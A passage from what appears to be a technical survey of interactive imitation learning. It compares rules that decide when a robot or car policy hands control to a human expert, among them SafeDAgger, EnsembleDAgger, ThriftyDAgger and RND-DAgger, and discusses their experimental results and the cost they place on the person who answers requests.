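3. The learner drives while the classifier's output is "safe", and the expert drives while it is "unsafe".
4. The expert labels only the "unsafe" images. These join the training data, and the program retrains both networks before the next round.

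Zhang and Cho expected the classifier's task to be easier than the policy's. The classifier might only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one, for example, while the policy has to find the right steering angle.

They tested the method in a car-racing simulator, using seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car. They set τ at 0.0025, on a steering scale from −1 to 1, so that about a fifth of the initial examples counted as unsafe. A policy trained only by behaviour cloning completed the test laps without trouble when the classifier could hand control to the expert, which drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the learner completed the laps without the expert. A policy trained by plain DAgger on the same number of images improved more slowly.

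The paper also reports that plain DAgger needed up to 39 times as many expert queries as SafeDAgger, but this figure depends on the design of the comparison. Plain DAgger labelled up to 390,000 images in a round and then kept a random 10,000 to 30,000 for training. If it had drawn the random sample before asking for labels, it would have needed no more labels than SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger's faster learning is better evidence for the method, since both policies trained on the same number of images and only the choice of images differed.

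The classifier is a network trained on recordings, so it can confidently output "safe" on a road shoulder it has never encountered. Retraining does little to correct this mistake, because the expert labels only the images that the classifier marks "unsafe". One reason to prefer an ensemble is that its disagreement does not depend on examples of the learner's errors.

### Two experiments with EnsembleDAgger

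Menda and colleagues first compared disagreement with discrepancy on a simulated pendulum, which a motor must bring to rest at a target position. The motor is weak, so even the expert, which is a formula, cannot succeed from some states. Because a state has only two numbers, angle and speed, the researchers could map all the states and mark where each rule let the learner act.

The learner was an ensemble of ten networks. Before each round, the researchers adjusted χ and τ until both rules let the learner act in the same share of the map. This share grew from round to round. Neither rule was stricter overall, so any difference came from where each one let the learner act.

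The disagreement rule let the learner act in states close to those the expert had labelled. The learner could move the pendulum to the edge of this region, where the expert took over and labelled the states just beyond it. Under the discrepancy rule, the learner could act in scattered states, many of them far from any data, where its output happened to match the expert's. The rule often blocked the learner near the expert's own path, so the data collected was little better than behaviour cloning would have produced. After three rounds, the learner trained under the disagreement rule could reach the target alone from a much larger region.

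Matching the expert by chance is not dangerous for a single step, because the learner does roughly what the expert would have done. The danger arises because the match is only approximate. A τ that allows harmless errors in the middle of the map also allows the same errors at the edge of the region from which the expert can recover, where they are no longer harmless.

Adjusting the thresholds before every round is impractical for larger problems because it requires a map. Menda and colleagues therefore repeated the pendulum experiment 30 times with fixed thresholds. With χ = 0.001, the disagreement rule led to no failures in any of the six rounds. Discrepancy rules with τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05 both led to some failures, and the learner improved more slowly under the stricter one. The disagreement rule also produced the best learner.

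The gap in failures may be partly due to the chosen thresholds, since both discrepancy rules let the learner act in many times more of the map. The faster learning is harder to explain this way, because giving the learner less freedom would normally slow learning. Even with no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate in any one round could be nearly 10%.

The second experiment used HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot from the previous section, which observes 18 numbers and controls six joints. An ensemble of five networks trained for seven rounds, and each round added one run of at most 100 steps. The researchers tried five values of χ from 0.02 to 0.5 and five values of τ from 0.2 to 5, and repeated each setting 100 times. They recorded how far the robot ran when the learner controlled it alone and when the learner and expert shared control.

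A looser threshold lets the learner explore more and improve faster, but the learner's mistakes lower the joint score. For the same loss in joint performance, the disagreement rule gave a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Combining the rules always gave a higher joint score than either rule alone, as expected, since the combined rule is stricter. At one setting, τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05, the combination also gave a slightly better learner than the disagreement rule alone. Menda and colleagues always kept τ at ten times χ, so better combinations may exist.

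HalfCheetah has no states that count as failures, so the joint score is only an indirect measure of safety. A robot that runs slowly can cover the same distance as one that falls over. The result is good evidence that disagreement is useful for choosing when the learner should act, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents.

### When familiar does not mean safe

Ensemble disagreement measures how unfamiliar a state is, not whether the car will crash. EnsembleDAgger links the two by assuming that the expert avoids danger. A careful driver keeps away from ditches, so states near a ditch are rare in the recordings. A state unlike any recording is therefore probably closer to danger, while a familiar state probably leaves room for a small error.

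The ensemble's members can disagree even where a mistake would do little harm. For example, an empty car park may be unlike anything in the recordings and still be one of the safest places to make a steering mistake. The members disagree there, so the learner interrupts the driver when it doesn't need to. This takes the driver's time, but the label is still useful for training.

Mistaking a familiar state for a safe one is worse. Suppose the driver's daily route passes through a gate with 20 centimetres of clearance on each side. The recordings contain hundreds of passes, so the ensemble members agree closely. But if the car's heading is 2 degrees off, it drifts 35 centimetres sideways over 10 metres and hits the post. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They call it a bottleneck, a place where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal. They also note that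 the disagreement test alone allows an error of any size if the state is familiar enough.

The discrepancy test is supposed to cover this case, but it uses the same threshold, τ, everywhere. Over those 10 metres, the car can be off in heading by about 1.1 degrees at the gate, and by 5.7 degrees on an open road with a metre to spare on each side. A threshold strict enough for the gate is therefore five times stricter than the road requires, and would keep handing control to the driver there unnecessarily. Ideally, the permitted discrepancy would shrink as the car came closer to danger. Menda and colleagues tried making it shrink as disagreement rose, then settled for two fixed thresholds because they were easier to interpret. A sliding limit of that kind would not help at the gate anyway, because disagreement is low there. ThriftyDAgger deals with such cases by also estimating the learner's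 chance of completing the task.

The experiments cannot show how common bottlenecks are. Menda and colleagues say that their test domain satisfied the assumption about risk. The pendulum's expert always moves towards a safe resting point, so states near its path are good places for a learner to practise. A surgical robot or a car in a narrow street would be a harder test.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption without using an ensemble. It computes a tube around the states the expert is likely to visit at each moment of a task. The learner may act near the centre of the tube, even if its action differs from the expert's, and the expert takes over when the state moves too far out. On four simulated control tasks, Lemmel and colleagues report fewer switches of control than with EnsembleDAgger. This measure of familiarity avoids Young's objection to disagreement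 because it does not depend on how several networks happened to train. However, the program must track how far the system is through the task to choose the right section of the tube.

An optional step checks whether the tube overlaps any known unsafe states. At the gate, this check could show before training that a familiar path runs close to the posts, if their positions had been specified.

EnsembleDAgger also assumes that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that when several actions are valid, ensemble members can disagree even in well-covered states, which leads to unnecessary requests for help. Menda and colleagues also did not offer a method for choosing χ and τ. *Physical AI* notes that HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to take over, learns an uncertainty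 threshold.

### Dropout as a cheaper trigger

DropoutDAgger, an earlier method by Menda and colleagues, measures the share of a network's dropout runs whose output is within τ of the expert's action. If that share is at least p, the learner carries out the average output. Otherwise, the expert acts.

Suppose the five steering angles from the shoulder came from five such runs, and the driver would steer 2 degrees to the right. With τ = 1.5, only two of the five outputs (40%), 1 and 2 degrees, are close enough to the driver's action. If p is 60%, the driver takes over, even though the average output matches the driver's action exactly. The rule combines discrepancy and disagreement in one number, but it requires the expert's action at every step. Without dropout, all the runs are identical and the rule becomes the same as SafeDAgger's.

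On HalfCheetah, DropoutDAgger was the only variant tested whose joint score stayed level with the expert's, and its learner improved about as fast as the others. Adding noise to the learner's observations lowered the joint scores of plain DAgger and SafeDAgger, but not that of DropoutDAgger. In the simulated room with noisy distance readings, DropoutDAgger trained the best learner, again without loss of joint performance. The results depended on tuning, as a smaller τ or a larger p brought learning down towards the level of behaviour cloning.

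*Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) tested whether uncertainty comes before an accident in the driving simulator CARLA, which neither of the experiments above did. Its method, UAIL, runs the network 20 times on each image with dropout and combines four measures of how much the outputs vary, including how much their distribution has changed since the previous image. UAIL adds up the scores over a short window of time and hands control to the human when the sum passes a threshold, so one noisy frame matters less than several uncertain frames in a row.

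The researchers took a network trained on two hours of human driving in one simulated town and tested it in another. They recorded collisions, crossings into the opposite lane and contact with the kerb, then checked whether a high score had appeared in the 3, 5 or 10 frames before each one. At about three frames a second, those windows allow up to roughly one to three seconds of warning. The combined score predicted these infractions better than the spread of the steering or throttle outputs alone. However, the network was already known to drive badly on the test routes, so the results may not carry over to ordinary driving.

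The scores also rose slightly in unfamiliar conditions. The median averaged 0.79 in the training town and 0.82 in the new one. The manoeuvre affected the score more than the town did. In the training town, with familiar weather and no other traffic, the median was 0.67 for going straight through a junction and 0.87 for turning right. A single threshold would therefore give many more warnings on right turns than on straight roads, and Cui and colleagues suggest different thresholds for different manoeuvres.

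They then had 12 people share control of the car with the network. In one condition the network took control at random 40% of the time, in another the program added random noise to the steering, and in the third UAIL decided when the human should drive. Each condition produced two hours of data, which the researchers used to train a new policy. The table gives the infraction rate during data collection and the new policy's success at junctions.

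| Who drives during data collection | Infraction rate | Success in training town | Success in new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 20.1% | 58% | 44% |
| Human with steering noise | 19.5% | 73% | 51% |
| UAIL | 13.8% | 74% | 61% |

UAIL's advantage is clearest in its new-town results and its lower infraction rate. In the training town, UAIL was only one percentage point ahead of steering noise, and the results have no error margins. The drivers found no condition significantly harder than the others.

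Uncertainty also helped select training data from existing recordings. Adding the most uncertain files to a small starter set produced a policy that succeeded 51% of the time in the new town, compared with 34% for the same amount of randomly chosen data and 40% for the full collection. Cui and colleagues suggest that the full collection mixed several driving styles, so more data did not necessarily improve the policy.

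### Labelling only the uncertain states

A learner that can crash without harm, as in a video game, does not need the expert to take over during a run. It can finish the run and ask the expert for labels afterwards. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses disagreement to choose which states to label.

1. The learner drives a complete run by itself.
2. The program measures the disagreement at every state, using 10 or 25 dropout runs in place of a true ensemble.
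3. The expert labels only the share α of states where the disagreement was highest.
4. These labels join the data, and the program retrains the policy.

In a car-racing game, Haridas and colleagues gave each method ten rounds and checked whether the car could complete a lap. With α at 20%, DADAgger succeeded in all ten trials, five with each number of dropout runs, while labelling a random 20% succeeded in two trials out of five. The researchers put the probability of a gap this large occurring by chance below 0.3%, but an exact test on these counts gives about 2%. With α at 40%, random labelling also succeeded every time, probably because neighbouring frames are so similar that skipping some loses little information. Choosing carefully which frames to label seems to matter mainly when labels are scarce.

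On HalfCheetah, DADAgger scored about the same as plain DAgger with a tenth of the labels, although neither matched the expert. In another test, the racing learner started with no demonstrations and built its own dataset over 50 rounds. This dataset had 746 examples, compared with 1,139 in the usual starting set. A policy trained once on it could complete a lap, while one trained on the usual set could not.

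However, 30 of those 50 rounds ended in similar failures. Haridas and colleagues sometimes saw the learner make wrong predictions with high confidence. The expert doesn't label the states where this happens, so the learner fails there again in the next round and again gets no label. Independent ensemble members would make this less likely, but dropout runs of a single network are far from independent.

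A fixed share also doesn't adjust to how often the learner meets unfamiliar states. If α is 20%, a run of 1,000 steps always produces 200 requests, whether the learner was in unfamiliar states for 20 steps or for 600. With a threshold on the disagreement, the number of requests would vary with the run, but someone has to choose the threshold.

### How the rules compare

These experiments use different tasks, networks and experts, so their results cannot be used to determine which rule is best. *DISEIL* (Khanal, Kumar A V and Rana, 2026) compares several of the rules under the same conditions on five simulated tasks, each with either exact state measurements or camera images. Every method received 20 additional demonstrations, one at a time, with retraining after each. The table gives the average success rates.

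| Task and input | Before | SafeDAgger | DropoutDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, state | 48.9% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 86.2% |
| Grid navigation, images | 47.0% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| Pushing a block, state | 46.2% | 82.0% | 84.8% | 85.9% |
| Pushing a block, images | 43.3% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| Lifting, state | 67.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Lifting, images | 66.4% | 99.6% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
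| Wiping, state | 47.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 86.8% |
| Wiping, images | 45.2% | 69.6% | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| Opening a door, state | 56.8% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| Opening a door, images | 43.1% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 83.0% |

Most of the differences are within a few points, and the standard errors range from 0.4 to 4.9 points. The exception is wiping from images, where both uncertainty-based rules beat SafeDAgger by about 14 points. EnsembleDAgger averages only a quarter of a point more than DropoutDAgger, despite the known weaknesses of dropout. The comparison measures how well the final policy performs, but not how often each rule would have prevented an accident.

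Khanal and colleagues' own method groups the learner's failures by where and how they begin, picks a common kind, and requests a demonstration from a suitable starting position. It matched or beat the best competing rule in all ten settings, with an average lead of 2.8 points. A rule that only determines when to ask can use several demonstrations on the same weakness. It can also call the expert so late that the demonstration shows how to recover from a mistake but not how to avoid it. But the grouping relies on exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

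### Disagreement as a training cost

All these methods assume that an expert is available to answer. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) uses disagreement when only recordings of the expert are available. Its method, DRIL, trains an ensemble once on the recordings, then keeps it fixed. A separate policy practises in the environment and is penalised whenever it takes an action on which the ensemble members disagree. The policy therefore learns to return to situations that the recordings cover.

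For discrete actions, the cost is the variance of the probabilities that the ensemble members assign to the chosen action. At a fork where every member assigns left a probability of 50%, the variance is 0. On the shoulder, if two members assign left a probability of 100% and the other two assign right 100%, the variance is 0.25. In practice, Brantley and colleagues set a limit near the top of the range of variances found on the demonstrations, and use a cost of −1 below the limit and +1 above it.

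The policy also keeps the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss, because avoiding disagreement isn't enough to reach the destination. For example, the expert might pointlessly turn back at a junction on 10% of days. The recordings cover both choices, so the ensemble members agree on the probabilities and neither choice is penalised for disagreement. A policy that always turned back would stay on familiar roads and never arrive. The cloning loss penalises that policy because the expert usually drove on.

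Brantley and colleagues prove that DRIL's expected cost is at most

expert's cost + 3 × u × κ × e × T.

Here u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the total, T is the number of steps, and e measures how close training comes to the best possible policy. κ depends on how well the demonstrations cover the states a policy can reach, and on how strongly the members disagree everywhere else. For any set of states counted as familiar, let a be the largest ratio between how often some policy visits a state in the set and how often the expert does, and let b be the smallest disagreement over any action in a state outside the set. Then κ is the lowest value of a/b over all possible sets.

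In a three-state example where behaviour cloning does badly, the expert never visits one of the states. The ensemble members' probabilities in that state are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. Since a is at most 1, κ is at most 12. With u = 1, the regret bound is 36 × e × T, which is smaller than behaviour cloning's e × T² when T is above 36.

The example draws its members from a distribution that guarantees disagreement in the unvisited state, but deep networks are not guaranteed to disagree. If they agree on an action in a state that the policy can reach but the expert never visited, b is close to zero and κ becomes so large that the bound is useless. The proof also assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible cost, which is hard to check for a deep network.

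Brantley and colleagues tested DRIL on six Atari games where behaviour cloning was weak, using between 1 and 20 recordings of an expert program. DRIL scored higher than behaviour cloning in most cases, and often matched the expert with only a few recordings. On six tasks with continuous actions, behaviour cloning was already strong, and DRIL did about as well except on a walking robot, where it did better with five recordings or fewer.

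DRIL saves the expert's time, but the policy needs a lot of practice. The training curves for the Atari games run to 20 million steps, which would be more than nine days of continuous driving at ALVINN's 25 images a second. The policy also has to make mistakes before it can learn from their cost, so it should be trained in a simulator. Haridas and colleagues point out that DRIL may not be able to learn from incomplete demonstrations. If the recordings stop before a roundabout on the only route, the disagreement cost discourages the car from entering it, and no driver is there to show the car how to get through.

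## Adding the risk of failure and the cost of interrupting people

The ensemble's members agree at the narrow gate in the previous section because the gate is familiar, so the ensemble gives no warning there. Hoque and colleagues mention other cases, such as a robot moving a fork towards someone's mouth or placing an object on a shelf without knocking over its neighbours. A fixed limit on the discrepancy does not solve the problem either, because an error that is harmless while a gripper moves through empty air can ruin a grasp. The learner also needs to estimate whether it will complete the task.

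The rules described so far also ignore what a request costs the person who answers it. Someone who is doing other work has to stop, look at the scene, understand it and take the controls before giving a single useful action. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues express the burden of an episode as

burden = C × (L + I).

C is the expected number of interventions, L is the delay in taking over and handing back, and I is the number of actions the person gives in each intervention. L is measured in steps, and each action takes one step.

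Suppose a remote driver needs 30 steps to take over a car and hand it back. Ten interventions of two actions each take 10 × (30 + 2) = 320 steps, while two interventions of ten actions each take 2 × (30 + 10) = 80 steps. The driver steers for 20 steps in both cases, so without the delay they would take the same time.

The formula leaves out the time a person spends watching the robot. This matters for HG-DAgger, where the human has to watch continuously to decide when to take over.

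### A stricter condition for handing back

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps SafeDAgger's rule for taking control from the learner but changes the rule for giving it back. SafeDAgger consults its classifier at every step, whoever is in control. If the threshold is 5 degrees, the classifier is always right, and the discrepancy over four steps is 5.2, 4.8, 5.1 and 4.9 degrees, control switches between the expert and the learner at every step.

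LazyDAgger makes three changes:

1. While the expert drives, the program has the expert's real action, so it measures the discrepancy instead of predicting it.
2. The learner gets control back only when the discrepancy falls below a second, lower threshold. If that threshold were 1.25 degrees, the expert would keep control through all four steps above.
3. The program adds random noise to the expert's actions during an intervention. The car drifts into neighbouring states, and the recordings then include corrections from those states too.

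Engineers call the gap between two such thresholds a hysteresis band. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 uses one for the same reason.

On three simulated robots with a program as the expert, LazyDAgger switched control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger, and its learners performed as well or better. The burden was lower on HalfCheetah for any delay, but on the other two robots it was lower only if each one-way handover took more than 4.3 steps on one and 7.6 on the other.

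Hoque and colleagues also tested the two switching rules on a real robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. The policy was trained on 20 demonstrations and did not change during the test, so any difference came from the rules. In ten trials each, the robot succeeded 8 times with LazyDAgger's rule, twice with SafeDAgger's and never without help. Control switched 21 times under LazyDAgger and 53 times under SafeDAgger.

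Part of the improvement came from the human supplying a larger share of the actions, 48% (43 of 90) under LazyDAgger's rule compared with 24% (34 of 142) under SafeDAgger's. Stopping the help too early was still a problem for SafeDAgger, because five of its eight failures were runs that reached the limit of 15 actions. The stricter condition cannot help when the learner never asks for help, which is what happened in both of LazyDAgger's failures.

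### ThriftyDAgger: estimating the chance of success

ThriftyDAgger keeps the stricter return condition but replaces the classifier with two scores. Its procedure is as follows.

1. The expert records demonstrations, and the program trains an ensemble of five policies on them. The disagreement between the members is the novelty score.
2. The learner runs by itself for some episodes, and the program records which ones reach the goal.
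3. A separate network learns to estimate the probability that the learner will reach the goal from a given state and action. The risk score is 1 minus this estimate.
4. The learner asks for help when novelty is above one threshold or risk is above another.
5. The human hands back control when the discrepancy and the risk are both below thresholds of their own. The risk threshold for returning control is lower than the one for asking.
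6. After each episode the program retrains the networks and recalculates the thresholds.

The training target for the network in step 3 is 1 in a state where the task is complete, and 0.9999 times the network's own estimate for the next state otherwise. If the estimate just after the gate is 0.6, the target just before it is 0.59994. Over many updates, the network learns backwards from the goal, so states that usually lead to the goal get high estimates and states that lead to a collision get low ones. The factor of 0.9999 has little effect here, reducing the estimate by less than 2% even after 175 steps.

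This estimate could identify the familiar gate as risky, but only after the learner had failed there. In the main experiment, the learner ran ten test episodes without help for every 2,000 steps of training. That is easy in a simulator, but on a road it would mean letting the car hit the gatepost. The program must also be able to recognise success. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near its training data, so a novel state triggers a request whatever its estimated risk.

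### A budget instead of a threshold

The person chooses a budget α, the share of steps at which the learner may ask for help. The program then sets the novelty and risk thresholds for asking at the (1 − α) quantile of their respective scores from states the learner has already visited. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 visited states, only the 10 most novel states exceed the novelty threshold, and only the 10 riskiest exceed the risk threshold. To decide when to hand back control, the program uses the average discrepancy on the human's states and the median risk on the learner's states as thresholds.

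This saves the engineer from choosing thresholds in units that are hard to interpret. But like DADAgger's fixed share, a quantile only ranks states against each other, so a learner that is about to fail half its runs and one that hardly ever fails would both have thresholds at the top 1% of their scores. Two tests with a budget of 1% each can also bring the total request rate to 2%. In the peg-insertion experiment, novelty triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%.

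The budget limits how often interventions start, but not how long they last. Half of the learner's own states have a risk above the median, so the human may have to keep control through many ordinary states before handing it back. This had a large effect on the results.

### Results on peg insertion

In this simulated task, a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a peg, both of which need precision. Every method except behaviour cloning started from the same 30 demonstrations and continued for 10,000 steps, with the human and the robot sharing control. Behaviour cloning received 45 demonstrations and no interventions. The table gives totals for the 10,000 steps, excluding the initial demonstrations, and the success of the final policy alone and with help.

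| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24/100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger (human decides) | 124 | 1,705 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| Risk score only | 60 | 2,555 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| Novelty score only | 87 | 936 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
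| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it also collected by far the most data from the human. In successful training episodes, it used an average of 43.6 human actions, compared with 7.8 for novelty alone. With a 1% budget for requests, the human controlled the robot for 42% of the steps. We can't credit the gap between 73 and 49 successes to the combination of scores alone, because the learner with both scores also trained on more than four times as many new actions as the learner with novelty alone.

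The timing of the human's actions clearly matters as well as their number. Using risk alone took 2,555 human actions and did worse than HG-DAgger with 1,705, and SafeDAgger used more human actions than LazyDAgger but succeeded half as often. Separating the two effects would require a comparison in which every method stops after the same number of human actions. Each method would also need several training runs, because the 100 trials here all test a single trained policy.

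ThriftyDAgger compares less favorably on burden than on success rate. Over all of training, its burden was 84 × L + 4,153 steps, and SafeDAgger's was 334 × L + 1,540. ThriftyDAgger therefore has a lower burden than SafeDAgger only if L is above about 10 steps. It has a lower burden than HG-DAgger only if L is above about 61 steps, although this second comparison leaves out the watching that HG-DAgger requires. Its burden is always higher than that of LazyDAgger, which used fewer interventions and fewer actions. Where ThriftyDAgger takes more effort, the person gets a better policy in return.

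There were too few trials with help to show a difference between the scores. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 20 of 20 trials and novelty alone in 18 of 20. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

On a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger in 56. Using novelty alone to decide when to ask for help led to 31 successes, and using risk alone led to 8. ThriftyDAgger again used the most human actions, 4,196 compared with HG-DAgger's 2,858, but the extra data did not raise its success rate above HG-DAgger's.

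The third test used a real surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs using only camera images. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger's in 10 and behaviour cloning's in none. With human help, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15. They used similar amounts of human data (347 and 301 actions), which removes most of the confound from data quantity, but a difference of two trials in 15 could easily be chance. The timing of ThriftyDAgger's requests for help was therefore about as good as a person's here, without anyone having to watch for trouble.

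### A random network in place of the ensemble

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) introduced RND-DAgger, which computes a novelty score without an ensemble. It uses one policy and two additional networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the states in the training data. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two outputs.

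Suppose the target outputs 0.70 for an image from the middle of the lane and the predictor, after training on many such images, outputs 0.69, so the score is 0.0001. For an image of the gravel shoulder, the target outputs −1.2 and the predictor, which has not been trained on such images, outputs 0.4, so the score is 2.56. The target's output has no meaning for driving, but it is a fixed function of the image, so the predictor can learn to match it, though only on images like those it was trained on.

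This works for much the same reason as an ensemble, since training leaves the networks' outputs unconstrained away from the data. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) examines the theoretical link. Unlike an ensemble's training targets, the random target involves no human actions, so the score does not reflect whether the driver turns left on some days and right on others. Biré and colleagues chose the method partly because comparing the learner's action with the expert's is unreliable when people's actions vary.

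RND-DAgger also has a minimum expert time. The expert keeps control until the score has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, between 5 and 30 in the experiments. Like LazyDAgger's second threshold, this prevents very short interventions.

Biré and colleagues compared the method with EnsembleDAgger on a racing game, HalfCheetah and a maze, using programs as experts and eight training runs per method. They also gave EnsembleDAgger the same minimum time. Each cell shows the final performance, followed by the number of times the expert took over.

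| Method | Racing | HalfCheetah | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 95.2%; 2,785 | 2,489; 1,452 | 62.6%; 2,871 |
| EnsembleDAgger with minimum time | 93.5%; 77 | 2,502; 315 | 70.7%; 2,034 |
| RND-DAgger | 94.4%; 368 | 2,490; 708 | 71.7%; 1,214 |

RND-DAgger needed far fewer takeovers than plain EnsembleDAgger, but much of the reduction came from the minimum time. RND-DAgger switched 1,985 times on HalfCheetah without the minimum time, more than the plain ensemble. When the ensemble also used a minimum time, it switched less often than RND-DAgger on two of the three tasks, although its 77 takeovers in the racing game are misleading because the expert kept control almost all the time. Final performance was similar when both methods used the minimum time, so these tests are little evidence that one novelty score is much better than the other.

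RND-DAgger did save expert time. In the maze it needed 27 minutes, compared with 80 for EnsembleDAgger with the minimum time. However, the 80 minutes include the expert actions that EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy test needs while the learner drives. A rule based on disagreement alone would not need those actions.

In a test with a human expert on the racing game, RND-DAgger matched HG-DAgger with a similar number of demonstrations and took less of the expert's time. Nobody had to watch while the learner drove, so the program could run the game faster than real time. However, the expert must take over at once when the score rises, which Biré and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible or dangerous in real time. They also expect trouble with camera images that contain irrelevant randomness. A flickering advertising screen beside the road could look new every time the car passed it. RND-DAgger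 would also miss the narrow gate, as disagreement does.

### One person, several robots

Robots that ask for help free the person to do other things, such as helping other robots. Hoque and colleagues tested this with ten people, who each looked after three simulated robots doing the peg task. Between requests, the participants played a card-matching game. A chime sounded when a robot needed help, and robots that asked at the same time waited in a queue. Under HG-DAgger, the participants didn't play the game because they had to watch all three robots. Each session lasted 350 steps, and the methods started from the same 30 demonstrations.

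| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Completed tasks | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger completed the most tasks with the fewest human actions, which is stronger evidence for its switching rule than the training results are. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Several found SafeDAgger frustrating because it kept asking for help in very similar states.

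Even so, the person was controlling a robot for 179 of the 350 steps. If requests grew in proportion to the number of robots, six robots would take up all of one person's time, and long queues would form before that. The order in which people answer requests then matters. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to allocate a few people among many robots and proposed a measure called return on human effort. With 100 simulated robots, their best allocation rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the rules they compared it with.

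More recent work uses real robots and other warning signals. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) sends help requests from several robots to whichever operator is free, oldest request first. Its failure detector, FLOAT, scores the current run by its distance to the closest demonstration rather than with an ensemble. It compares whole sequences of camera images, as the policy's own image network encodes them, so it can tolerate a brief oddity that would trigger a score based on a single image.

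ARMADA also handles states that even a person cannot recover from, such as a cup of marbles spilled on the table. The robot retraces its path to the last point where the score was at most a fifth of its current value, while someone resets the scene. The operator then demonstrates the correct action from there.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on four real tasks, including hanging up a mug and folding a towel. Over three rounds, the success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain of Sirius, an earlier method that needs a person to watch throughout. The human share of the work fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, though it started higher in Yu's system because of the rewinding. Removing the rewinding made the gains noticeably smaller, so the improvement in the policy can't be credited to the detector alone.

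Running three robots at once for 20 minutes produced more than twice as much intervention data as running one, and the resulting policy did better in a new scene. The three robots worked in three different scenes, so both the amount and the variety of the data may have helped. Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT sometimes gave false alarms when a grasp took unusually long, and detected some early failures late. People still have to reset the scene, which limits how many robots one person can handle.

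*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works within this limit by dividing the work between two people, who supervise twelve robots. The robots run a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. One person walks among the robots, resets scenes and presses a key when a robot needs help. The other stays at a virtual-reality station and takes over whichever robot the system connects, so the person who takes longest to train only demonstrates. Success rates reached 80% to 95% on four real tasks, and the robots completed tasks 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as with the original model.

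HELP also trains a network to predict takeovers, using the moments when the floor operator pressed the key as positive examples. This could eventually reduce the need to watch the robots, but a predictor trained on one person's choices may also miss what that person missed. Until the predictor is reliable, someone has to watch all twelve robots, and the burden formula doesn't include that time.

The formula also treats every human action as equally useful. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined the interventions of eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress had stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Interventions also took longer than ordinary demonstrations, relative to the shortest way of doing the task. So DAgger's assumption that the human is an expert does not quite hold for someone who has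 just taken over from a stuck robot.

Some of that poor data comes from the handover, when people hesitate or move the controls abruptly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of collective learning across 96 robots, filters out this data in its multi-robot version of HG-DAgger. The policy learns sequences of typically 30 actions, which last about one second, and the program keeps a sequence only if a human supplied every action in it. At that length, one 40-step intervention contains 11 overlapping sequences that can be kept, while four 10-step interventions contain none.

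## Setting the threshold and testing the alarm

The rules in the previous two sections all compare a score with a threshold, which someone has to choose. Menda and colleagues left the choice to the engineer, and Hoque and colleagues replaced it with a budget for requests. An engineer who wants few false alarms might start with a threshold that the score exceeds on only 1% of ordinary steps. But ALVINN processed 25 images a second, and at that rate 1% is still 900 steps an hour of ordinary driving.

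### Many tests in one episode

The learner compares its score with the threshold at every step, so one episode contains many tests. Suppose an ordinary episode has 200 steps, and at each step the score has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. The score then stays within the threshold for the whole episode in 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of episodes. The other 87% or so contain at least one false alarm, meaning a request for help in an episode that the learner would have completed by itself. To reduce that to 5%, the engineer would need a threshold that the score exceeds at only about 1 step in 3,900.

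A simpler remedy is to ask for help only after two consecutive steps exceed the threshold. The probability that a given pair of consecutive steps both exceed it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. An episode has 199 such pairs, so about 2% of episodes would contain a false alarm.

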